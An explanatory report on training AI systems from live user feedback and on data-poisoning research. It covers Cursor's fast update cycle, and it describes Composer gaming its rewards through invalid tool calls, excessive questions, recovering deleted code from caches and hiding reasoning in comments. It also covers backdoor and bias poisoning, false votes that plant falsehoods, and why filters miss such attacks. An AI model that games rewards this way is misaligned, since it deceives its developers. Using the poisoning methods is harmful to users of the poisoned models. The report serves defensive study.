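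Small updates should also be easier to diagnose. A five-hour schedule produces about 34 updates a week. If engineers notice a fault at the end of the week, they can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, finding the responsible update in at most six tests. They then have five hours of data to search instead of a week's, and a rollback loses little. Software engineers have long argued for releasing code in small pieces for the same reasons.

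This works best for faults that appear suddenly and that someone notices soon. If each update adds two wrong answers on a 2,000-question test, each drop looks like random variation, but after a week the assistant gets 68 more questions wrong than it did at the start. Engineers therefore need to compare each candidate with a much older version as well as the latest one. If they discover a backdoor 30 days after it was introduced, going back to a clean checkpoint means discarding 144 updates.

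### What simulated tests leave out

Developers mostly train coding agents on simulated tasks, in copies of the software environment where the agents will work. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A developer can have another model play the user, but that model's mistakes about people affect the training.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that scores on public benchmarks also often track real usefulness only loosely. In two popular sets of software repairs, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, the median task requires changing 7 to 10 lines of code. The median is 181 lines in CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its engineers' work sessions. CursorBench's instructions are also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. In one CursorBench task,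 the agent gets a brief complaint about a failed retry and server logs full of irrelevant warnings, and has to trace the failure to a bug in a build tool.

Even a good private test covers only what its designers included. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team trained a model to look for bugs in code changes and had their own colleagues try it repeatedly. An early version flagged many harmless changes. Its reward had given equal weight to precision (the share of its warnings that were right) and recall (the share of real bugs it found), so the team put more weight on precision. Another version kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. It had no efficient tool for looking up definitions, so the team added one and retrained the model.

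This is good evidence that real use reveals problems that a reward score doesn't. But the people giving feedback were employees, and the team retrained between trials, not several times a day. By working this way, a company can get some of the benefit of live use without letting strangers influence the weights.

### Why Cursor updated so quickly

Cursor trained directly on its customers' reactions. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

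0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depended on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often.

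Cursor needed fast updates because of how this kind of reinforcement learning works. Training moves the weights in the direction given by

average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the output)

The average has to be over outputs from the model being trained, which engineers call on-policy data. Once an update changes the model, the previous day's sessions show how users reacted to the old version. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each old example by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one, but the correction can be very noisy. If the old version gave a certain reply 1% of the time and the new one gives it 50% of the time, each recorded case of that reply counts 50 times, and a few unusual reactions can dominate the result.

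Tab's engineers needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. Composer does longer tasks, and its full cycle took about five hours. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each step needs a large batch. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped.

The tests before each release, which included CursorBench, had to fit into the five hours along with everything else. They are also reliable only if the model has never seen the answers. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of the company's code had accidentally entered that model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, which consists largely of tasks from that code. Cursor has removed the code from the data for future models. Nothing suggests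 that this happened to Composer, but the accident shows how easily a trusted pre-release test can become unreliable.

### What the live comparison measured

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, in which different users get different versions at the same time, the share of edits kept rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from people doing their own work. The published results don't include the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error.

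The rate at which users keep edits can also rise without the model getting better. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 80 edits out of 100. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 72 out of 80. The rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users have eight fewer useful edits. Dissatisfied messages might fall too, because there would be fewer bad edits. Reporting the number of kept edits per request would show whether this had happened. Cursor has reason to check, since Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

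### How Composer exploited its rewards

Both faults that Cursor described came from outcomes its reward failed to penalise. For the invalid tool calls, suppose a success scored 1 and a failure −1. A genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, so training would make such attempts less likely. The software discarded sessions with invalid calls, so those calls went unpenalised and would become relatively more common. The engineers fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting the invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also scores −1, a genuine attempt becomes the better choice. The engineers don't explain how they first noticed the problem.

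Composer asked too many questions for a similar reason, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Tab also received no penalty when it showed nothing, as its designers intended. Composer's engineers wanted it to ask questions when a request was unclear, but the reward never discouraged it from asking too many. They caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and then changed the reward.

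### Whether users expose a model that cheats

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. The model can learn to exploit any part of the system that collects reactions or turns them into rewards. But they expect real users to expose cheating that a simulation would reward.

They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it assumes away the difficulty, because reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want, as was the case with both of Composer's faults. The engineers don't credit users with finding either fault. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance couldn't affect the training while the software was discarding those sessions.

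Developers can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, the model worked out a deleted function's signature (its inputs and outputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor used AI agents as monitors to find both workarounds. While training Composer 2, its researchers also saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and they added rewards to correct this kind of behaviour.

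Careful monitoring therefore explains these discoveries better than live use does. Live use has an advantage when users do something no designer thought to simulate and the result annoys them. It helps much less when users like the fault, as they did with OpenAI's flattering update, or can't see it. Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit with a security hole could easily go unnoticed for that hour, be rewarded and stay in the user's code for months.

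### Hostile users

Jackson and colleagues worry about a model that exploits its rewards, but they describe no defence against users who exploit them. They mention no limit on how much one account can contribute, no check on who supplied a reaction and no search for groups acting together. Cursor may have had such defences without publishing them.

The channel was open to many people. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded in May 2026 that Cursor could train its models on the prompts, code and editor actions of users who turned off its Privacy Mode. A few dishonest accounts would barely change an average over billions of tokens. They could matter more on a rarely used software library, just as 200 false accounts could dominate the votes on one router.

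Fast updates also help an attacker experiment. Someone who plants misleading feedback waits up to a week to see whether it worked if the system updates weekly, but with updates every five hours, they could see the result the same day, adjust their approach and try again.

Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. With fewer users, each person's reactions would influence the model more, although an employer knows who its employees are.

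### When the right answer arrives late

Programmers usually react to an edit quickly, but in other fields it takes much longer to learn whether a model was right. In fraud detection, the true label typically arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). A fraud model updated every five hours would go through 144 to 864 updates before its developers learned whether a decision had been right. They would have to train on old labels or on faster, less reliable signals.

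Old labels are a problem if fraudsters have since changed their methods. Many techniques for adapting to drift assume that labels arrive immediately, which *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes is rarely true of systems in production. The severity of the problem depends on how long labels take to arrive compared with how quickly fraudsters change methods. If they switch every two weeks and labels take at least 30 days, every new label describes a method they have already abandoned, however often the model is retrained.

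Developers can try to estimate accuracy without labels. One common open-source method, confidence-based performance estimation, uses the model's confidence. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 decisions, the method estimates that about 950 are right. But if a new kind of fraud appears and the model's confidence stays the same, the estimate will still be 950 even if only 800 are right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates typically overstate accuracy during drift, which is when developers most need them. An alternative built on Mastercard data estimates the decline only month by month.

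*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) proposes adapting statistical process control, the method factories use to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. The results look promising in simulations. But without labels, a monitor can detect only changes in the inputs, such as a rise in foreign transactions. If the transactions look the same but different ones are now fraudulent, the monitor can't detect the change.

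Updating quickly can do harm when the apparent change isn't real. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) distinguishes real drift, in which the correct answer for a given input has changed, from corruption, in which an upstream fault has altered the input data. Both can raise the error rate in the same way. Retraining is the right response to drift, but after corruption it fits the model to bad data. The paper therefore adds rollback as a separate response, with a check for broken data feeds that can run before labels arrive.

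Dishonest feedback is harder to distinguish from drift than a broken feed. It leaves the inputs looking normal but changes the answers attached to them, as real drift does. If customers suddenly start rejecting replies that mention a fee, the company may have abolished the fee for some of them, or a group of accounts may be lying. A system that adapts within five hours will learn from the feedback before anyone finds out which explanation is right.

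### Cursor since March 2026

The cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 may no longer be central to how Cursor trains its models. Composer 2.5, which followed in May, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and also learned from short written hints inserted where it had made a mistake. In his talk in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described A/B tests and users' votes and comments as an outer loop that the company uses to find what to improve. Its engineers then write tests and harder training problems, and the model trains on those.

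Under that arrangement, people review users' reactions before they can affect the model's weights. A false complaint might lead to a misguided test, but an engineer has a chance to notice the problem before the weights change. This review makes the company's updates somewhat slower.

Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had finished buying the company. The two had already trained Grok 4.5 together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents, so user data still matters. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training the next model on example answers that Grok 4.5 rewrote and other models filtered, then using reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run that favoured problems taking many hours. None of these announcements mentions updating a model every few hours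 from live reactions.

Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the Cursor product became Grok Build at the end of November but kept the software that runs its agents. Cursor's *Composer* page still offers Composer 2.5 and links to the March account, but it doesn't make clear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Longer tasks would make that cycle harder to sustain, because users can't judge a job within five hours if it takes longer than that to finish. Jackson and colleagues expected tasks to get longer, and predicted that feedback would become less frequent but clearer because users would be judging finished work instead of single edits.

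## Whether poisoned examples can be recognised in a dataset

Filtering data before training protects a system only if the filter can find the poisoned examples, and there may be very few of them among many good ones. Researchers have tested how few poisoned examples an attack needs and how many a filter catches, and both results vary a lot with the kind of attack.

### How few documents an attack needs

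*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times.

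Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 by the end of training in models of every size.

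For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which here would have been 260 million tokens. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, the attack also needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

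The team chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues carried through later training relied on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Neither experiment showed that 250 documents can plant a harmful behaviour that lasts into a finished product.

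### Finding 250 examples in a million

Suppose the broadband company has a million training examples, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, which would be a good result by the standards of the studies below.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 225 | about 50,000 |
| Kept | 25 | about 950,000 |

Only about one in 223 of the removed examples is poisoned. The general formula is

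share of flags that are right = bc ÷ [bc + (1 − b)f]

where b is the poisoned share of the data, c is the share of poisoned examples the filter catches and f is the false positive rate. When b is tiny, the clean examples dominate the bottom line however good the filter is. An employee who spent one minute on each flagged example would need 21 working weeks to read them all, so a company that retrains weekly would have to delete them unread. Losing a random 5% of the data might do no harm, but filters flag mostly unusual examples.

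The company couldn't tell from the number of flags that someone had attacked it. On a million clean examples, the filter would flag 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 218 if each flag were independent. The attack adds about 212 flags, which is less than one standard deviation.

The filter may still have worked. Since 100 documents were too few in the tests by Souly and colleagues, the 25 that remain would probably do nothing. As with false votes, though, an attacker who expects the filter can compensate by sending more:

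examples to plant = examples needed ÷ (1 − c)

If the attack needs 250 poisoned examples, a filter that catches 90% forces the attacker to plant 2,500, while one that catches 5% raises the number only to 264. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to add more examples. Someone with a website can generate 2,500 pages in an afternoon, but someone who needs a paying customer's account for every few conversations can't produce examples that quickly. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set.

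### Filters that knew how the poison was made

Detection would have fallen far short of a 90% catch rate against Phantom Transfer, the attack in which a biased model writes harmless-looking answers. Draganov and colleagues took their prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They had Google's Gemma-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write the answers with a bias towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. After deleting the answers that revealed the subject, they trained GPT-4.1, its smaller version GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on the rest. They then asked each model about 50 questions, such as which religion it liked best, and counted how often it named the subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

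The researchers tried eleven defences on the data. One was a control that deleted a random tenth of it. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each came in two versions, one for a defender who knows nothing about the attack and one for someone with inside knowledge. The informed judge received the attack's subject and method, the name of the model that wrote the answers, and examples of what to look for. Another defence had a different model reword every answer. Four more, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, used numerical representations of the text. The last was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison.

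No version of the judge or the word-frequency filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge did worse than chance, flagging 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of the poisoned ones. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject after training on the data that Gemma-3 wrote.

| Subject | Random tenth deleted | Informed word-frequency filter | Informed judge | Every answer reworded |
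|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so most of the differences between the control and the two filters could be due to chance. Rewording lowered the figure for all four subjects. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% and of Catholicism from 66% to 32%, though mentions of the UK rose. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal, which seems to understate the effect of rewording. Rewording is still far from a complete defence, and it requires a model to rewrite the whole dataset.

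The researchers trained the classifier on poisoned examples for the same four subjects, an advantage no real defender would have. Even so, it sorted examples into the right one of five groups only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Deleting every example it didn't classify as clean eliminated the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three attacks still worked between 34% and 56% of the time.

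Nobody knows exactly what carries the bias. The researchers suspect faint habits of wording and framing that models associate with the subject from their original training. The bias partly survives rewording and transfers much better through open-ended prompts, which leave more room for style, and both results fit that idea. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time when trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts, but less than a fifth of the time when trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open ones.

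These experiments have important limits, besides the fully poisoned data in the main tests. The attack mostly changed the trained model's stated preferences. The team also built a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. This version survived the informed judge and the rewording too, but half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned. The team didn't try reinforcement learning, coding tasks or long answers, and didn't formally test whether people reading the data would notice a pattern. Changed preferences can still do harm, even if they seem minor next to a backdoor that deletes files. The broadband company, for example, would have a real problem if its assistant quietly came to prefer one reseller.

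### Attacks that the same filters stop

Draganov and colleagues also ran their filters on older attacks to check that the filters worked. In one published backdoor dataset, every poisoned example contains the same made-up word. The uninformed word-frequency filter caught all of them and flagged nothing else. The uninformed judge also caught them all, with a false positive rate of 6%.

The informed filters did just as well on a dataset of facts about Hitler that leads a model to adopt his persona. They caught every example with almost no false alarms. On a set of examples about Israeli dishes that was meant to change a model's behaviour more subtly, the informed judge found every example, while the word-frequency filter found none. The team then rebuilt two attacks that hide a coded message in the choice of ordinary-looking answers. A GPT-5 judge that was given the codebook removed all 1,035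 coded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

Filters are therefore worth running. They stop attacks that leave something visible in each example, such as a strange word, a false fee or a known code, and attackers who have not studied the defence will often leave such traces. The gibberish documents in the 250-document study would probably be among the easiest to catch, because half a page of random tokens looks unlike the rest of a training set. But the informed judge got its perfect scores when the defender already knew the attack, and in Phantom Transfer filtering failed even with that knowledge.

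### Number or share

Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found.

Both results may be right, because one attack plants a backdoor and the other a general preference. Clean training data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to that trigger. A general preference affects ordinary answers, and every clean example moves those back towards normal. Neither team tested this explanation. The Kerkoporta experiments, in which 240 poisoned examples failed and 1,200 worked reliably, don't help to test it either, because the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together.

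If an attack's success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, the broadband company can weaken a bad supplier's influence by mixing in trusted data, even if it can't tell which examples are bad. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, adding trusted data does very little, and a company that collects more data every week gives an attacker more chances to slip in the few examples they need.

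### Reading the dataset as a whole

A bias too faint to see in one answer may show up in the average of thousands. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried this on datasets like the ones above. Their method has four steps:

1. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Clean models answer the same prompts, and the program subtracts the average of their lists from the suspect answer's list.
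3. The program averages these differences over the whole dataset.
4. It compares the result with the lists for a large vocabulary of possible topics and picks out the 20 closest.

If the defender had a clean copy of the model that wrote the poison, the 20 topics included one related to the true bias 97% of the time, and one related to some other bias in the test 7% of the time. If the defender had to compare against different models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, was 0.83 with the clean copy and 0.46 with different models. The method usually finds the general area rather than the exact subject; for example, it sometimes confused Reagan with Stalin, and New York with the United Kingdom.

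To see why averaging helps, suppose the poison shifts each answer by 0.02 in some direction, while ordinary answers vary by 1. Nobody could see that shift in one answer. Averaging n answers shrinks the random variation to 1 ÷ √n, so the shift stands out by

visibility = poisoned share × shift per example × √n

With 52,000 poisoned answers, the shift is 0.02 × 228, or about 4.6 times the remaining noise, which is easy to detect. If only a tenth of the answers are poisoned, the shift falls to about 0.5 times the noise, which is too small to detect. For 250 poisoned examples in a million, it would be only 0.25 times the noise, even if the poison shifted each one by a full unit.

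Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with one bias each. Their method can't determine whether a dataset is biased for or against its topic, or identify which examples to delete. It does show that the poison leaves a trace in the data, contrary to one natural reading of Phantom Transfer. Averaging over a dataset is most likely to reveal attacks that need to poison a large share of it.

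### Smaller amounts of poison

Two other studies tested filters on datasets in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned, closer to what a dishonest contributor could manage.

Companies sometimes collect fine-tuning examples from the public. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes a few ordinary-looking examples that make the trained model more likely to repeat other people's contributions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, all about mathematics, and used three programs that detect anomalous text and one language-model judge to look for the poisoned examples. They ran each program on the questions, the answers and both together, for a total of ten tests including the judge.

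In the best of the ten tests, the filter caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In half of the tests it caught none. The judge caught about 4% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly worse than picking at random. It had instructions to check whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy, and the poisoned examples met all three criteria.

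Even the best filter would probably not have stopped the attack, because it would have missed about 61 poisoned examples. In a separate test, 50 were enough to make one model repeat 8.8% of its training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. The filter's flags would also be much less reliable in a larger dataset where poison is rarer. If there were 250 poisoned examples per million and the filter's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned.

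Preference data can be harder still to check, because the label on a poisoned comparison may be an annotator's honest choice. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that generate images. They altered good pictures in ways people couldn't see but that changed the output of the reward model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers. For instance, the encoder might encode a picture of fruit as if it showed strawberries. They paired each altered picture with a worse one and let annotators choose. In a blind test with 120 pairs, the annotators preferred the altered picture 92% of the time and flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs as odd.

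The team tested six statistical detectors. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean pairs, the best detector caught 6.4% of the poisoned ones, and at 5% it caught 23.8%. These figures may overstate how well it detects poisoning, because the poisoned pictures came from a different image generator than most of the clean ones, and the detector may partly have learned to recognise the generator. Two of the detectors flagged poisoned pairs less often than clean ones.

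In a set of 45,000 comparisons with 900 poisoned, the best detector at the 5% setting would remove about 214 poisoned pairs and 2,200 clean ones, lowering the poisoned share only from 2% to about 1.6%. In a simpler version of the attack, where the researchers also controlled the votes, a poisoned share of 1.5% was enough to shift a reward model strongly. The hidden version requires the attacker to know which image encoder the developer uses, which is realistic for developers who build on public ones. The attack also failed in some cases. It hardly ever got one model to draw cats in an anime style, apparently because that model seldom produced such pictures in the first place.

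### Poison spread over several training stages

A developer who checks each dataset separately may accept a small amount of poison in each. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether these small amounts add up. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, the preference data or both to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase appears. The models had 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

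When only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the poison seemed harmless after clean preference training, which brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model. The table gives results for the smallest model when preference training used DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons.

| Poison in fine-tuning data | Poison in preference data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
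| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing one stage at a time creates an illusion of safety. Their evidence for DPO is only moderately strong, because poisoning the preference data alone worked more than nine times in ten and splitting the poison between stages worked only slightly better. The two totals of 1.5% also represent different numbers of examples, because the percentages refer to different datasets. The 0.5% in fine-tuning was a share of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse, or about 22 examples.

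The case is stronger for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons and fine-tuning on poisoned data each had almost no effect alone, but together they largely succeeded in the bigger models. The combination failed on the smallest model. It also failed when a stage of clean DPO came between the two, because the DPO suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning before the poisoned reward model could reinforce it.

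Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor much earlier and with far more poison, which may explain why it survived clean training when these backdoors seemed to vanish. But poisoned examples may still be unsafe to keep even if a backdoor stops working after later training. An adaptive system goes through a new stage of training with every update, and poison that the filter misses in one update could combine with poison in a later one. Sanderson and colleagues tested only two or three stages, so it is unknown how much this would happen over dozens of weekly updates.

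### What provenance adds

A record of who supplied an example can be useful even if nothing in the example's content shows that it is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

With provenance records, the broadband company can check each supplier's answers separately for bias. Suppose one supplier wrote a tenth of the 52,000 answers in the earlier example, and all of that supplier's answers carry the hidden shift. Averaged over the whole dataset, the shift is about half the size of the noise. Averaged over the supplier's 5,200 answers alone, it is 1.4 times the noise, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If the supplier sends the same number every week, after ten weeks the company will have 52,000 of its answers and the shift will be 4.6 times the noise, but the company may already have trained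 on most of those answers.

If a language model wrote the answers, the record should also say which model, because the method of Jürß and Liò worked much better with a clean copy of that model for comparison. A dishonest supplier could name the wrong model. A company worried about this could provide the model and run it on its own computers.

Provenance also lets the company limit how much of a dataset any one supplier writes, which should weaken attacks whose success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Once somebody recognises one poisoned example, the company can trace everything else from the same source, so even a filter that catches only 5% of poisoned examples could be a useful alarm. If a source has planted 250 examples, the filter would flag about 12, and an investigator would need to recognise only one.

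Looking for poisoned examples by source works badly when they have no common source. An attacker could spread 250 documents over 250 websites or pay 250 real customers, so that each source supplies only one unremarkable example.

### What would settle the question

Developers need to know how a model behaves after training on a filtered dataset that originally contained a realistic amount of poison, and none of the existing experiments measured this. Draganov and colleagues retrained models on filtered data, but nearly all of the data was poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea, and Duan and colleagues, used realistic amounts of poison but measured only how much of it the filters caught.

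A better test would use two teams. One would hide poison in a large, realistic dataset, at levels from a few hundred examples to a few per cent, with goals such as planting a backdoor, a preference for a product or a false fact. The other team would not know the goal, the amount or whether a given dataset was poisoned. It would filter the data while discarding no more than perhaps 1% of the clean examples, then put a model through every stage of training that a real product gets. The attackers would then see the result and try again. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects them. A system that retrains every week loses part of that advantage because attackers can adjust their examples between rounds, so a test with only one round would overstate how well the filter works.

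The most useful result would be how many more poisoned examples the attackers needed because of the filter. If they needed 100 times as many for every goal, even after several tries, and the model still handled rare requests well, developers would have good reason to focus mostly on checking data. If they needed only twice as many, filters would be an easy way to stop careless attackers, but developers would need other protection against careful ones.

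## How far a few people can move a system through feedback or memory

Developers who train on users' votes often count on honest users to outnumber dishonest ones. But false votes can dominate a topic on which few honest people vote, as the router example showed. Experiments on language models give some idea of how much a few people can change through such votes or through entries in an assistant's memory.

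### False facts planted by voting

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model a falsehood. The attacker could type requests and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but couldn't write the model's replies. A user can't vote for a reply the model never gives, and voting for one it always gives teaches it almost nothing. The attacker therefore used requests that led the model to state the truth in some replies and a falsehood in others, and rewarded the falsehoods.

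In the main test, the falsehood was that an invented animal called a wag is real and lives in African jungles. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of rated answers. The training method, KTO, uses single thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, whereas DPO needs pairs of replies.

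They then asked the model questions about wags, each with one true and one false answer to choose from. The model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included an ordinary question about wags. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the attack.

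A model that guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so the 51% result shows that the model no longer reliably chose the true answer. Only the 65% result shows that it learned to favor the false one.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its original answers about wags and false financial news, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for invented animals and 8% for financial news.

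Computer code was the exception. When only 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model repeat something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new fact. If so, false votes could more easily get the broadband company's assistant to waive fees too often than to describe a product that doesn't exist.

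The training method also made a big difference. When the researchers repeated the wag test with DPO, they reported only 11% for the two-answer questions and 5% for the open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is far weaker. They also trained only small models. GPT-5 stated the falsehood in 43% of its replies to the attacker's requests, which shows that an attacker could get false replies to vote for from a much stronger model, but not that the votes would change that model.

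The version of *LLM Hypnosis* listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference calls for stronger defences but doesn't propose any. One possible defence is to ignore votes on replies that mostly repeat the user's words, because in these experiments the attacker's message contained the falsehood. That wouldn't stop an attacker who waits for the model to state it unprompted. Capping each account's votes would also help.

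### Why thousands of honest votes gave little protection

The financial tests used false but plausible headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the US stock market. Without poisoned examples, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1% of the data, it did so 73% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary votes failed to cancel the false ones because they pushed the model's weights in unrelated directions. Suppose each false vote raises the model's preference for the false headline by 1 unit. A vote on a recipe or a poem might change that preference by 0.01, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The totals would then be:

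- 100 false votes raise the preference by 100.
- 10,000 unrelated votes mostly cancel one another, and typically change it by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in either direction.
- 100 honest votes against that same headline lower it by 100, which cancels the attack.

The researchers didn't measure these directions, so this remains a hypothesis, though it fits their results well.

How the developer uses the votes also affects the result. If the training program goes through every vote once, adding honest votes makes the training longer but doesn't remove any false ones. If the developer instead picks 2,000 of the 10,100 votes at random, only about 20 of them will be false. Random selection restores some of the protection people expect from a large number of votes, but it would also discard 80% of the honest votes, including the few on rare topics.

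The ordinary votes in these experiments weren't about the false claims. Real users ask about the stock market, and some would reject a false headline, so the results probably overstate the danger for popular topics. They are more realistic for subjects that hardly anyone asks about, such as an unpopular router.

### How much preference data an attacker must corrupt

A theoretical result from 2025 seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new comparisons to a clean dataset. The attacker wants the trained model to follow a chosen policy, which here means a complete set of choices covering every situation. For one kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and for tasks with a single step, they proved that the attacker never needs more than about this many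 comparisons:

(λw² + 2Nw) ÷ 0.278

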